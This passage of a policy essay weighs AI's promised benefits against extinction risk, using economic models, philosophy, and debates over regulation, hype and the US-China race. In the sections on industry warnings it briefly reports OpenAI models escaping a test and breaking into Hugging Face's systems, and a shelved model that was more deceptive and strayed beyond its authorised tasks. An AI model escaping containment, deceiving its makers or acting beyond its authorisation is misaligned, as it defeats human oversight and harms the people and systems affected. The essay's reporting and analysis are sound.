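How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Jones's formula is then v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. v reaches 10 when ln c is 4, which means people are about 55 times richer than today. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33%.

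Economists often assume that the value of extra wealth falls faster than that as people get richer. They measure the rate with a number called risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If risk aversion is 2, the formula becomes v = 7c − 1, and v reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. Society should then run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of about 4%. If risk aversion is 3, society should stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

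The chance of extinction that the benefits could justify falls from one in three to one in twenty-five if we assume extra money is worth less to people who already have plenty. The two calculations are otherwise the same, including in what the AI can do and how dangerous it is.

The results are also very sensitive to the danger, d. If d is 2% instead of 1%, another year loses 12% in expected lives and gains only 10%, so society should stop at once, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says that his values for d are "completely made up".

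In a second model, he replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start and allows AI to lengthen lives. The table gives the largest risk worth taking. The last column shows the case where AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
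| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth is worth little in the lower rows. When risk aversion is 2, a year of life today scores 6 on Jones's scale, and no amount of money can raise it above 7. That improvement would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of catastrophe. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would provide half of the benefit anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen. Houlden (2024) extends Jones's analysis in *'The AI Dilemma'* and also finds that growth without AI weakens the case for taking large risks.

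Longer life changes the result because it directly offsets the danger. Someone with three cars gains little from a fourth but would still gain a great deal from another healthy decade.

Jones also tried giving more weight to future generations. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk then shrinks towards zero. If it also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. In Jones's model, society must accept the longer lives now or lose them forever, which explains the apparent conflict with Bostrom's 2003 essay. Jones says it may be better to wait until the risk is lower.

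### Popper's concrete evils and Berlin's broken eggs

Karl Popper criticized this kind of reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI, in a 1947 address in Brussels published as *Utopia and Violence* (1948). He argued that science can't settle which ideal society is best, so people committed to different ideals can't resolve their differences by argument alone. Reaching an ideal also takes a long time, and its planners have to stop everyone from changing their minds along the way. Popper thought this led to propaganda, suppression and finally violence.

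Popper's alternative was to fight "concrete evils" such as poverty and disease by direct means, for example by building hospitals or guaranteeing a minimum income. People can agree about such evils because they suffer from them or know someone who does. He also insisted that no generation should be sacrificed for the happiness of later ones.

Popper's rule allows some promises about AI. A promise to cure cancer addresses a concrete evil that people suffer now, while "universal prosperity" is closer to the distant ideals he distrusted. It is less clear whether superintelligence counts as a direct means of curing disease. If a specialised program could find the same drug, building a superintelligence would be a very roundabout way to get it. His rule against sacrificing a generation also counts against waiting millions of years for a slightly safer future.

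Isaiah Berlin made a related argument in *A Message to the 21st Century* (1994). He blamed the twentieth century's worst crimes on people who were certain that a perfect society was possible. He argued that anyone who truly believes this must conclude that "no price can be too high" to reach it, and that such believers go on sacrificing people even though the perfect society never arrives.

Jones's model contains a mathematical version of Berlin's fear. With logarithmic utility, unlimited wealth has unlimited value, so any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking. Jones finds this unappealing, and partly for this reason he prefers utility curves with an upper limit. Berlin argued that liberty, equality, security and other values conflict, so no society can have all of them in full. It is hard to treat an outcome as infinitely good if it must sacrifice some good things for others.

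*Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous* (Maden, 2023) quotes an earlier essay in which Berlin added that the sacrifice is certain while the ideal is not. This is a weaker objection to expected value, because the calculation already discounts a benefit that may never come. It also fits AI less well than revolutions, because the deaths from disease are certain if nothing changes, whereas the catastrophe is only possible. Berlin allowed that sacrifices for short-term goals might be justified when people are desperate enough, and a dying patient may well be. AI's builders would also die in the catastrophe they risked. This gives them a reason to be careful that revolutionaries who shot other people did not have, though it will restrain them only if they believe the danger is real.

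### Who estimates the risk, and who agreed to it?

With logarithmic utility, Jones's answer switches from running the AI for decades to stopping immediately as the yearly risk rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so a company that wanted to continue could sincerely choose the lower figure, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Popper borrowed from the courts the rule that people are poor judges of cases in which they have a stake, and it applies to such a company.

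Jones's model also suggests that the rich should be the most cautious, because more money would add little to lives that are already comfortable. Yet some of the richest people in the world are leading the race to build AI. They may expect longer lives, think the risk is small or believe that rivals would build the same systems anyway. Bostrom mentions "glory, profit, influence" as other reasons for haste, none of which benefits the other people who share the danger.

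Qualifications can also get lost when people with a stake in the result repeat a calculation. Bostrom asked readers of the online version of his 2026 paper not to fixate on the numbers, and said that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. He also wrote in the paper that his analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the argument in his newsletter (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 445*) under a heading that ended "so we should go for it", though he did mention that slowing down might make sense at the very end. The mathematician Olle Häggström also read the paper as mostly a case for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

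Even an honest and accurate estimate of the risks and benefits would not solve the problem of consent. Surgeons ask their patients before operating, but AI companies haven't asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Good odds don't remove the need to ask, just as I may not bet my neighbour's house without her permission, even on terms she would probably have accepted.

Many people would have good reasons to refuse, because no single launch date for superintelligence would suit both young and old. In Bostrom's model, a healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence would bring, so waiting a year doesn't shorten her expected life. She should want to wait as long as the risk of catastrophe keeps falling. If research removes a tenth of that risk each year, an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying within the year should want to launch once it drops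 below about 32%.

Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. That is true only if the gains reach them. Without any sharing, AI could triple output but halve workers' income, in which case poor workers would have risked their lives and ended up poorer.

Bostrom says in a footnote that his risk figure could also represent the share of humanity that dies. The calculation behind the 97% limit would therefore also favour a plan certain to kill 96% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Jones says the same is true of his model, though he expects many people to judge extinction more harshly than an equal number of deaths spread over the population. Someone might accept such a gamble for herself, but nobody else is entitled to accept it for her.

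We can't require everyone to agree to a risk, because one refusal would then stop almost any public project. Patients who might have lived with better medicine haven't agreed to wait for it either. Countries usually deal with shared risks through elected legislatures, independent regulators and compensation for those harmed. These are imperfect substitutes for consent, but they let people object and replace the officials who made the decision. But a catastrophe would also kill people in countries that had no say in the decision, and after extinction there would be no one left to compensate.

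### Delay also kills

The best reply to all these objections is that delay could also lead to deaths. If superintelligence could end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean about 62 million more deaths. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to an expected 82 million deaths, without counting anyone born later. Judged only by lives saved, a year's delay would therefore be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. The actual number of deaths from delay would be smaller, because new treatments need trials, factories and clinics before they can save anyone.

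Andreessen is right to count the deaths that slower progress might cause, but he should also count the deaths that a safer launch might prevent.

Defenders of speed also point out that refusing to decide is a decision, because if governments do nothing, AI companies will set the pace and everyone will bear whatever risk those companies choose. A badly designed pause could make matters worse. Bostrom worries that it might push the work into secret military programmes, require oppressive surveillance or become a permanent ban. He also fears that computing power would keep growing during the pause, making progress dangerously sudden once it ended.

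Besides choosing between speed and a ban, governments can spend money to reduce the danger. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, if a life is worth $10 million. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

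Popper's gradual approach also allows bold technology. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he favoured reforms that people could correct if they went wrong. A revolutionary AI system for designing drugs can meet this standard, because doctors can test each drug and withdraw the bad ones, but a system that nobody could switch off would not. Real systems will often be harder to classify, since each new model may look like a small step from the last, and developers might not recognise an irreversible step until they had taken it.

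### When a benefit is large enough

The claim that a large enough benefit justifies any risk of catastrophe depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the value of a good future has no upper limit. If it does have one, there is a limit to the acceptable risk, however much the builders promise. The second is that the benefit will be lost forever if people don't take the risk now. If it would still be available later, waiting for a safer launch may be better than launching now or giving up.

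A promise of wealth justifies very little risk of catastrophe unless extra money remains valuable to people who already have a lot. In Jones's second model, the highest acceptable risk is about 5% when risk aversion is 2 and about 2% when it is 3, and it would be lower if waiting made the launch safer. Anyone who accepts either level of risk aversion and thinks the risk is 10% can't justify the launch by the wealth it would bring.

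Saving lives is a much better reason, and it can justify a substantial risk if the patients who need the cures would get them, if safety research is making too little progress to be worth waiting for, and if people without a stake in the project have checked the estimates. The decision should also belong to a body that answers to the people at risk, and no AI company does.

Cures can help justify the risk only if they depend on the dangerous system. When risk aversion is 2, Jones's limit is 29% if AI alone can halve the death rate. If safer tools could achieve half of that improvement, his formula would lower the limit to about 18%. If they could achieve all of it, the limit would be about 4%. How much danger anyone could justify therefore depends heavily on whether medicine needs general AI systems or specialised ones like AlphaFold would be enough, which Klein and Amodei disagree about.

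## Do warnings of catastrophe also serve the people who give them?

AI executives often tell the public that their products might kill everyone, a warning few other industries give. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people who distrust the industry's promises think such warnings help the same companies as the promises do.

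One of these critics is James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay of December 2025, he argues that talk of a future catastrophe turns the builders of AI into "humanity's reluctant guardians". That role happens to require a great deal of investment, little regulation and authority for a few people. He and other critics make four claims between them, which need different evidence:

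- Advertising: a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, so warnings help to sell it.
- Distraction: people who worry about extinction pay less attention to the harm AI is already doing.
- Protection: frightened governments pass rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.
- Race or central authority: the danger seems so great that people accept a rush to beat a rival, or a body with sweeping powers to prevent disaster.

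None of these claims settles whether the danger is real. A locksmith who warns the neighbourhood about burglars will sell more locks, but the warning may still be true.

### Guardians and decoys

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues make the broadest version of the charge in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (2026). They use "Project of AI" to mean the effort by companies and investors to gain wealth and power through building AI. They call a topic a decoy if it seems to challenge this effort but draws attention away from it. In their account, companies create some decoys on purpose, and well-meaning critics create others.

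| Decoy | What people argue about | What they overlook, according to Vertesi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | What AI really is | How a vague word helps companies attract money and enter new markets |
| Inevitability | When powerful AI will arrive | Who is choosing to build it, and who will own it |
| Disruption | How many jobs AI will replace | How firms use AI as a reason to restructure and move work abroad |
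| Safety | How to make the models safe | Whether their makers should have so much power |
| Regulatory | Which rules AI products should follow | How established companies help to write the rules |

The inevitability decoy works even when forecasts are wrong. People can revise the expected date of AGI and still believe it is coming, and in the meantime a risky investment looks necessary. Vertesi and colleagues think that even consulting local people about how AI should be used can strengthen this belief, because the consultation starts from the assumption that AI will be used.

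The safety decoy depends on "safe" having several meanings. A safe model may be one that doesn't discriminate, doesn't help anybody build a weapon, or doesn't wipe out humanity. A company can do well on one of these and let people assume it has done well on the others. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic publicised its resistance to taking humans out of decisions about weapons, while Altman assured the public that the American military would follow OpenAI's "safety principles".

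The decoy theory's weakness is that almost any concern about AI fits it. Vertesi and colleagues say that the Project of AI absorbs even the attention people give to biased algorithms and chatbot-assisted suicide, although they call these harms reprehensible. If companies benefit whether people ignore a harm or protest about it, their success can't show that the protest helped them. Vertesi and colleagues prefer higher taxes on capital gains and stronger antitrust enforcement. These are good answers to concentrated wealth, but lobbyists can weaken a tax bill as easily as a safety bill.

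They also treat what AI can do as much less important than who controls it, and refer to chatbots and "sloppy" video generators. Three months after they posted their paper, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Better containment might have prevented that, but breaking up OpenAI or taxing its investors would not have.

O'Sullivan's best evidence is that OpenAI's employees and Microsoft reversed Altman's dismissal in November 2023. He concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". But the episode shows only that the directors who tried to restrain Altman lost, and they could have lost even if they were sincere. O'Sullivan's proposals are also close to those of some people he criticises. He suggests that developers might have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and that international agreements could limit the most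 dangerous research, both of which many people who fear extinction have asked for.

### Does danger sell?

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a study of how to regulate AI that can't do what its sellers claim, gives an example. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments would use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd very accurately. Someone who believes the software is that accurate may overlook a more likely harm, such as an employer rejecting an applicant because a program misread her face.

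Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies Vinsel's idea to warnings of extinction and suggests that people give them "when they're selling something". Sceptics have a good example from February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world reported that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

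The charge of criti-hype was easier to make when the models were weak, because it depends on the warnings being exaggerated. It is hard to call a warning about hacking exaggerated after a model has hacked another company.

It is also unclear whether fear attracts customers. In Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's experiment, a worrying text about AI's energy use made people less inclined to use chatbots, though extinction is a very different concern. Investors and generals are a more plausible audience, since they may conclude that a technology this dangerous must also be valuable.

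Many people who warn about AI have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 so he could criticise the industry freely. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of machines that improve themselves to mathematicians of the 1950s and 1960s, long before there was a market for it. People who give warnings can still have other interests. MIRI relies on donors who believe in the danger, and its leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, are selling a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They may therefore benefit from alarm, but a reader who believed the book would want to shut down the AI companies.

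Musk is a harder case because he has both warned about AI and sold it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) defends him against the charge that he used warnings to raise sales by noting that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the charge. The gift suggests that he meant what he said, but it doesn't show that the warnings never helped him, and in 2023 he founded his own AI company.

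A better test is what companies give up. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well. OpenAI also put on hold its largest planned training run of this kind. Its new monitoring system needs about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors, and the company said that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

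Two larger sacrifices followed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

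OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to be careful. Another incident could have brought lawsuits or new laws, and the head of one AI safety nonprofit told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). But the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which made it a bad time to delay products. The delays were fairly short, and a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

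A cynic could still call the August announcement an advertisement, because OpenAI's statement that Astra might have reached a "critical" level of skill at cyberattacks suggests to buyers that the model is very good at computer security. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is much harder to explain as advertising. Reuters reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, and a company is unlikely to gain by admitting these faults.

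Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the advertising theory very well either. It has long had a reputation as the more worried company, yet a few days before OpenAI's announcement it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Reassurance can also sell products, but if warnings and reassurances both count as advertising, the theory no longer predicts how a company will behave.

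### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harm?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI was already causing harm. The worry is that individuals might care less about present harms after hearing about extinction, or that institutions might give those harms less time and money.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings of catastrophe affect individuals in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of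 the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, participants rated how likely these outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. Participants in the third gave all three ratings. The table shows how the headlines about extinction changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no such result.

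| Rating of present harms | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing them, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | – | -0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative, but only one is. That fall of 0.42 just missed statistical significance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it didn't recur in the larger experiment a few weeks later. Reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about what AI could do now, and this rise of 0.18 was the only significant change. In every group of the last experiment, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

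The headlines also raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. That belief might help companies advertise their AI as powerful, but Hoes and Gilardi did not ask whether people wanted to buy it.

People could give every danger a high score in these ratings, because a high score for one did not require a lower score for another. Ministers' time and research budgets are limited, however, so an hour or a pound spent on one danger is not available for the rest. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments count against a simple theory of distraction, but notes that they do not settle whether warnings divert funding and regulators' attention. The participants also read only a few headlines, and may have reacted differently from people who had heard such warnings for years.

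Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about extinction mobilised people least in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children mobilised them most. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the famous warnings of 2023 and rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand limits on AI, so they had no reason to play down a message that worked.

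The evidence about institutions is more mixed. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument premise by premise and found it largely unsupported. They point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk, though anyone can check these examples.)

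O'Sullivan reads Biden's order differently. He accepts that it mentioned civil rights and labour but says its strictest duties applied to the largest models, including ones nobody had built yet. Both descriptions are accurate, because Swoboda and colleagues count the subjects the order covered, while O'Sullivan looks at where its duties were strictest. Neither analysis shows what the order would have contained if nobody had warned of extinction. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

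The clearest example of an institution narrowing its interests is Britain's AI Safety Institute, though politics may explain the change better than fear of extinction does. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This resembles the displacement O'Sullivan fears, but the institute also took on fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms, and the change came as the new American administration was attacking AI rules about bias.

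People may be more easily distracted from concentrated power than from bias or deepfakes, because it produces fewer shocking stories to keep it in the news. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) thinks that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. He may be right about the years before 2025, but since then both Altman and Amodei have combined warnings about losing control of AI with warnings about who will own it.

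### Would safety rules protect the largest companies?

In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the developers of powerful AI. Vertesi and colleagues compare this to railway owners helping to write railway laws, which then favoured existing companies over new ones. A $10 million licence fee, for example, would be easy for OpenAI to pay but might be too much for a start-up.

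Not every safety cost protects large firms. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that OpenAI's 20% monitoring cost will make it harder for new companies to build leading models, but a small developer would pay the 20% on a much smaller bill. The protection comes from fixed costs, such as designing the monitoring system and keeping staff on call to respond to it.

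Legislators can also exempt small companies. The bill that Newsom vetoed applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and one of his objections was that it ignored the risks from smaller models. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which would be surprising if such rules protected them.

The large companies have worked hard to fight regulation. While Altman was calling for regulation in 2023, OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to soften its AI Act, as *Time* revealed that June. Two years later, Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Goldman that he liked some of OpenAI's policy ideas from April 2026,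 such as auditing and incident reports, but also pointed to this lobbying.

Anthropic has taken the other side, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had already responded to Anthropic's support for such rules by accusing it of using fear to capture regulators. The charge of seeking protection is therefore more plausible against Anthropic than against OpenAI, though some of the laws Anthropic supports apply only to the largest developers, including Anthropic.

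In 2026, people across the AI industry began to ask for limits on how fast they could go. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). It asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not call for a pause. It said that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A company that stops by itself loses customers and staff to its rivals and may not make the world much safer, but a rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. In September, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow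 the AI race* (2026).

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of five is, on average, as unsure about what comes next as if it were choosing among five equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

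Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Reinforcement learning can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep building more dangerous systems without exceeding it.

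Either company might prefer a measure that suits its own models, but Kaplan's motive doesn't affect whether his objection is right. Limiting the leaders would give everyone else time to catch up, so the proposal would protect their lead only if proving that a model is safe cost so much that few others could afford it.

An agreement to slow down could still benefit the companies at their customers' expense. Competitors who jointly hold back better products can spend less on research and keep charging for the old ones. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for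 safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

Critics blame the companies for racing, while customers are suing them for talking about stopping. A public rule would serve both groups better than a private agreement, because legislators could debate it openly and outsiders could check whether companies obeyed. It would also take away the companies' excuse that they can't slow down alone. As early as November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that the whole field might need to slow down. Since then, its president has made political donations to a fund that opposes many of the people who would write such a rule.

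### Do the hopeful and the fearful share an ideology?

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres think people who predict catastrophe from AI and people who predict paradise belong in the same group. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Roughly, these movements favour improving human beings through technology, spreading intelligent life into space, preparing for machines smarter than people, or using careful reasoning to do as much good as possible, including for people in the distant future. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their work as an explanation of why so many people want to build AGI. Their paper's subtitle connects the movements to eugenics and to the promise of utopia.

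On this view, people like Yudkowsky fear AI because it could destroy a magnificent future, and people like Andreessen welcome it because it could bring that future about. Torres worries most about what believers might do to protect that future, since people who expect paradise could think any means justified. The main evidence for this worry is arguments like Bostrom's, in which a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh many lives today.

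Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of this. Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most people, such as the belief that minds descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who agree on elections, free speech and equality before the law but on little else. The label “TESCREAL” can help an outsider notice what both sides take for granted.

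But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Philosophers of every school discuss repugnant thought experiments, and Brennan finds little evidence that longtermists act on theirs. The actions Torres complains about include raising money and advising governments, which most social movements do. Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thought AI might kill everybody within 30 years would worry about it, whatever they believed about the distant future.

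Brennan is right about the logic, since someone with no interest in space colonies can still want her children to survive. The acronym is also a poor guide to who benefits, because it groups MIRI, which wants to halt the most advanced AI, with an investor who wants no restraint.

Gebru and Torres have a stronger case about history. Musk and others founded OpenAI partly because they feared what Google might do with powerful AI, and most of Anthropic's leaders came from OpenAI, where they had worried that extreme risks were being neglected. Both companies were attempts to make AI safer, and each added another competitor. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had perhaps done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind get funding. Yudkowsky would consider that a terrible result, because his warnings served other people's ambitions while he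 was sincerely trying to stop them.

### The race with China

The fear that a rival will win has probably helped AI companies more than the fear of extinction. The argument for racing has four steps:

1. AI may give one country a decisive military or economic advantage.
2. China will pursue that advantage whatever the United States does.
3. The United States must therefore stay ahead.
4. Anything that slows American companies helps China.

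The last step can support almost any request. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American companies could not train on copyrighted works. It also asked for relief from state AI laws. That October it asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. OpenAI thus presented both paying authors and funding data centres as questions of national security.

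American policy has followed a similar line. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order to remove barriers to AI development, and later orders sped up the building of data centres and promoted exports of American AI. After Congress declined to ban state AI regulation for ten years, Trump tried to restrain the states with another order in December 2025, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. By November 2026 he had softened a little, saying "I don't mind guardrails" provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. The commitments AI companies signed with him that September are voluntary.

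The security case for staying ahead is serious. OpenAI's Astra may be able to carry out gravely damaging cyberattacks, and any government would want its own defenders to have such a model before a hostile state did. Hackers linked to the Chinese state have broken into American telephone networks, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that a similar group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. China's best models are only months behind. If the United States stopped alone, another government might still build the dangerous systems, perhaps with fewer precautions, and Americans couldn't vote it out. A lead could also give American companies time to be careful.

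But the fourth step does not follow from the other three. A law that made companies protect their models from theft would slow development, but it would also make it harder for China to steal them. Testing a model before the army uses it also takes time, but the army should want those tests. A lead does not give anyone time to be careful if each extra month becomes a reason to go faster. The second step is also open to question, because China's choices may depend on whether the United States would accept limits that both countries could verify.

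The government has not always treated the AI race with China as its first priority. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters said this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the decision is still hard to reconcile with the claim that the country can't risk the delay a state safety law would cause.

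Fear of extinction more often leads to calls for an authority that could stop everyone. MIRI wants an international agreement to limit the training of the most advanced AI, which would require inspectors to keep track of the chips. O'Sullivan worries that public debate will look like a luxury if people believe extinction is at stake. The inspectors could also abuse their powers, and an agency that knows where every advanced chip is could favour the companies it likes. But the agreement would give power mainly to governments, and the AI companies would lose the chance to build the product their valuations depend on.

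Vertesi and colleagues point out that people who compare AI to the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, tend to leave out the guilt that many of its scientists felt. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

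## How can a well-founded hope be told from a cover for harm?

The fear of a German atomic bomb was a good reason to start the Manhattan Project but not to finish it. A hope can likewise start as a good reason and become an excuse, so it isn't enough to ask whether the people who first held it were sincere.

Many critics of AI's promises begin by asking who gains from them. If they conclude from the answer that the promises are false, they are arguing from motive, which means rejecting a claim because of the speaker's reasons for making it. C. S. Lewis mocked such arguments in 1941 by inventing a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, whose father says that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and whose mother replies that he only says so because he is a man. The father is right whatever his reasons. Likewise, a cure for cancer would work even though it would also make an AI company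 richer.

Motives matter when listeners have only the speaker's word. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cure most cancers by 2035, and then hears an executive predict it. If the executive would have said so whether or not it was true, the prediction is no evidence, and the reader should stay at 10% rather than drop to zero. If executives make such predictions in 90% of the cases where the benefit arrives and 60% of the cases where it doesn't, she should move up to about 14%.

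A promise can also be true and still serve as a cover for harm. The Suez Canal worked, but peasants were forced to dig the first part of it. Joshi's audit found real savings from small AI systems, and companies cite those savings when people ask about the power that much larger systems need. Showing that a benefit will arrive therefore doesn't show that it justifies what people do in its name.

### The case for hoping

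In *Techno-Optimism* (2022), John Danaher defends a modest kind of hope. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in making the good prevail over the bad. An argument for this view needs a standard of what is good, facts about the present or future, a judgement that those facts add up to more good than bad, and evidence that technology is a major reason why. In a reply to Danaher, the philosopher Peter Königs discusses a weaker view, that technology only has to make the world better. The weaker view is enough for judging a single project. A hospital, for example, can decide whether to buy a scanner without knowing whether life is good on the whole.

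Danaher thinks the most serious objection to optimism is that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead. He calls it "unassailable", though he points out that it counts against confident pessimists too. He therefore gives up on strong optimism and defends four more modest claims. The first is that technology could help the good to prevail. The second is that whether it does depends partly on what people do together. The third is that people are more likely to try if they believe they can succeed, and the fourth is that they should therefore cultivate that belief and act on it.

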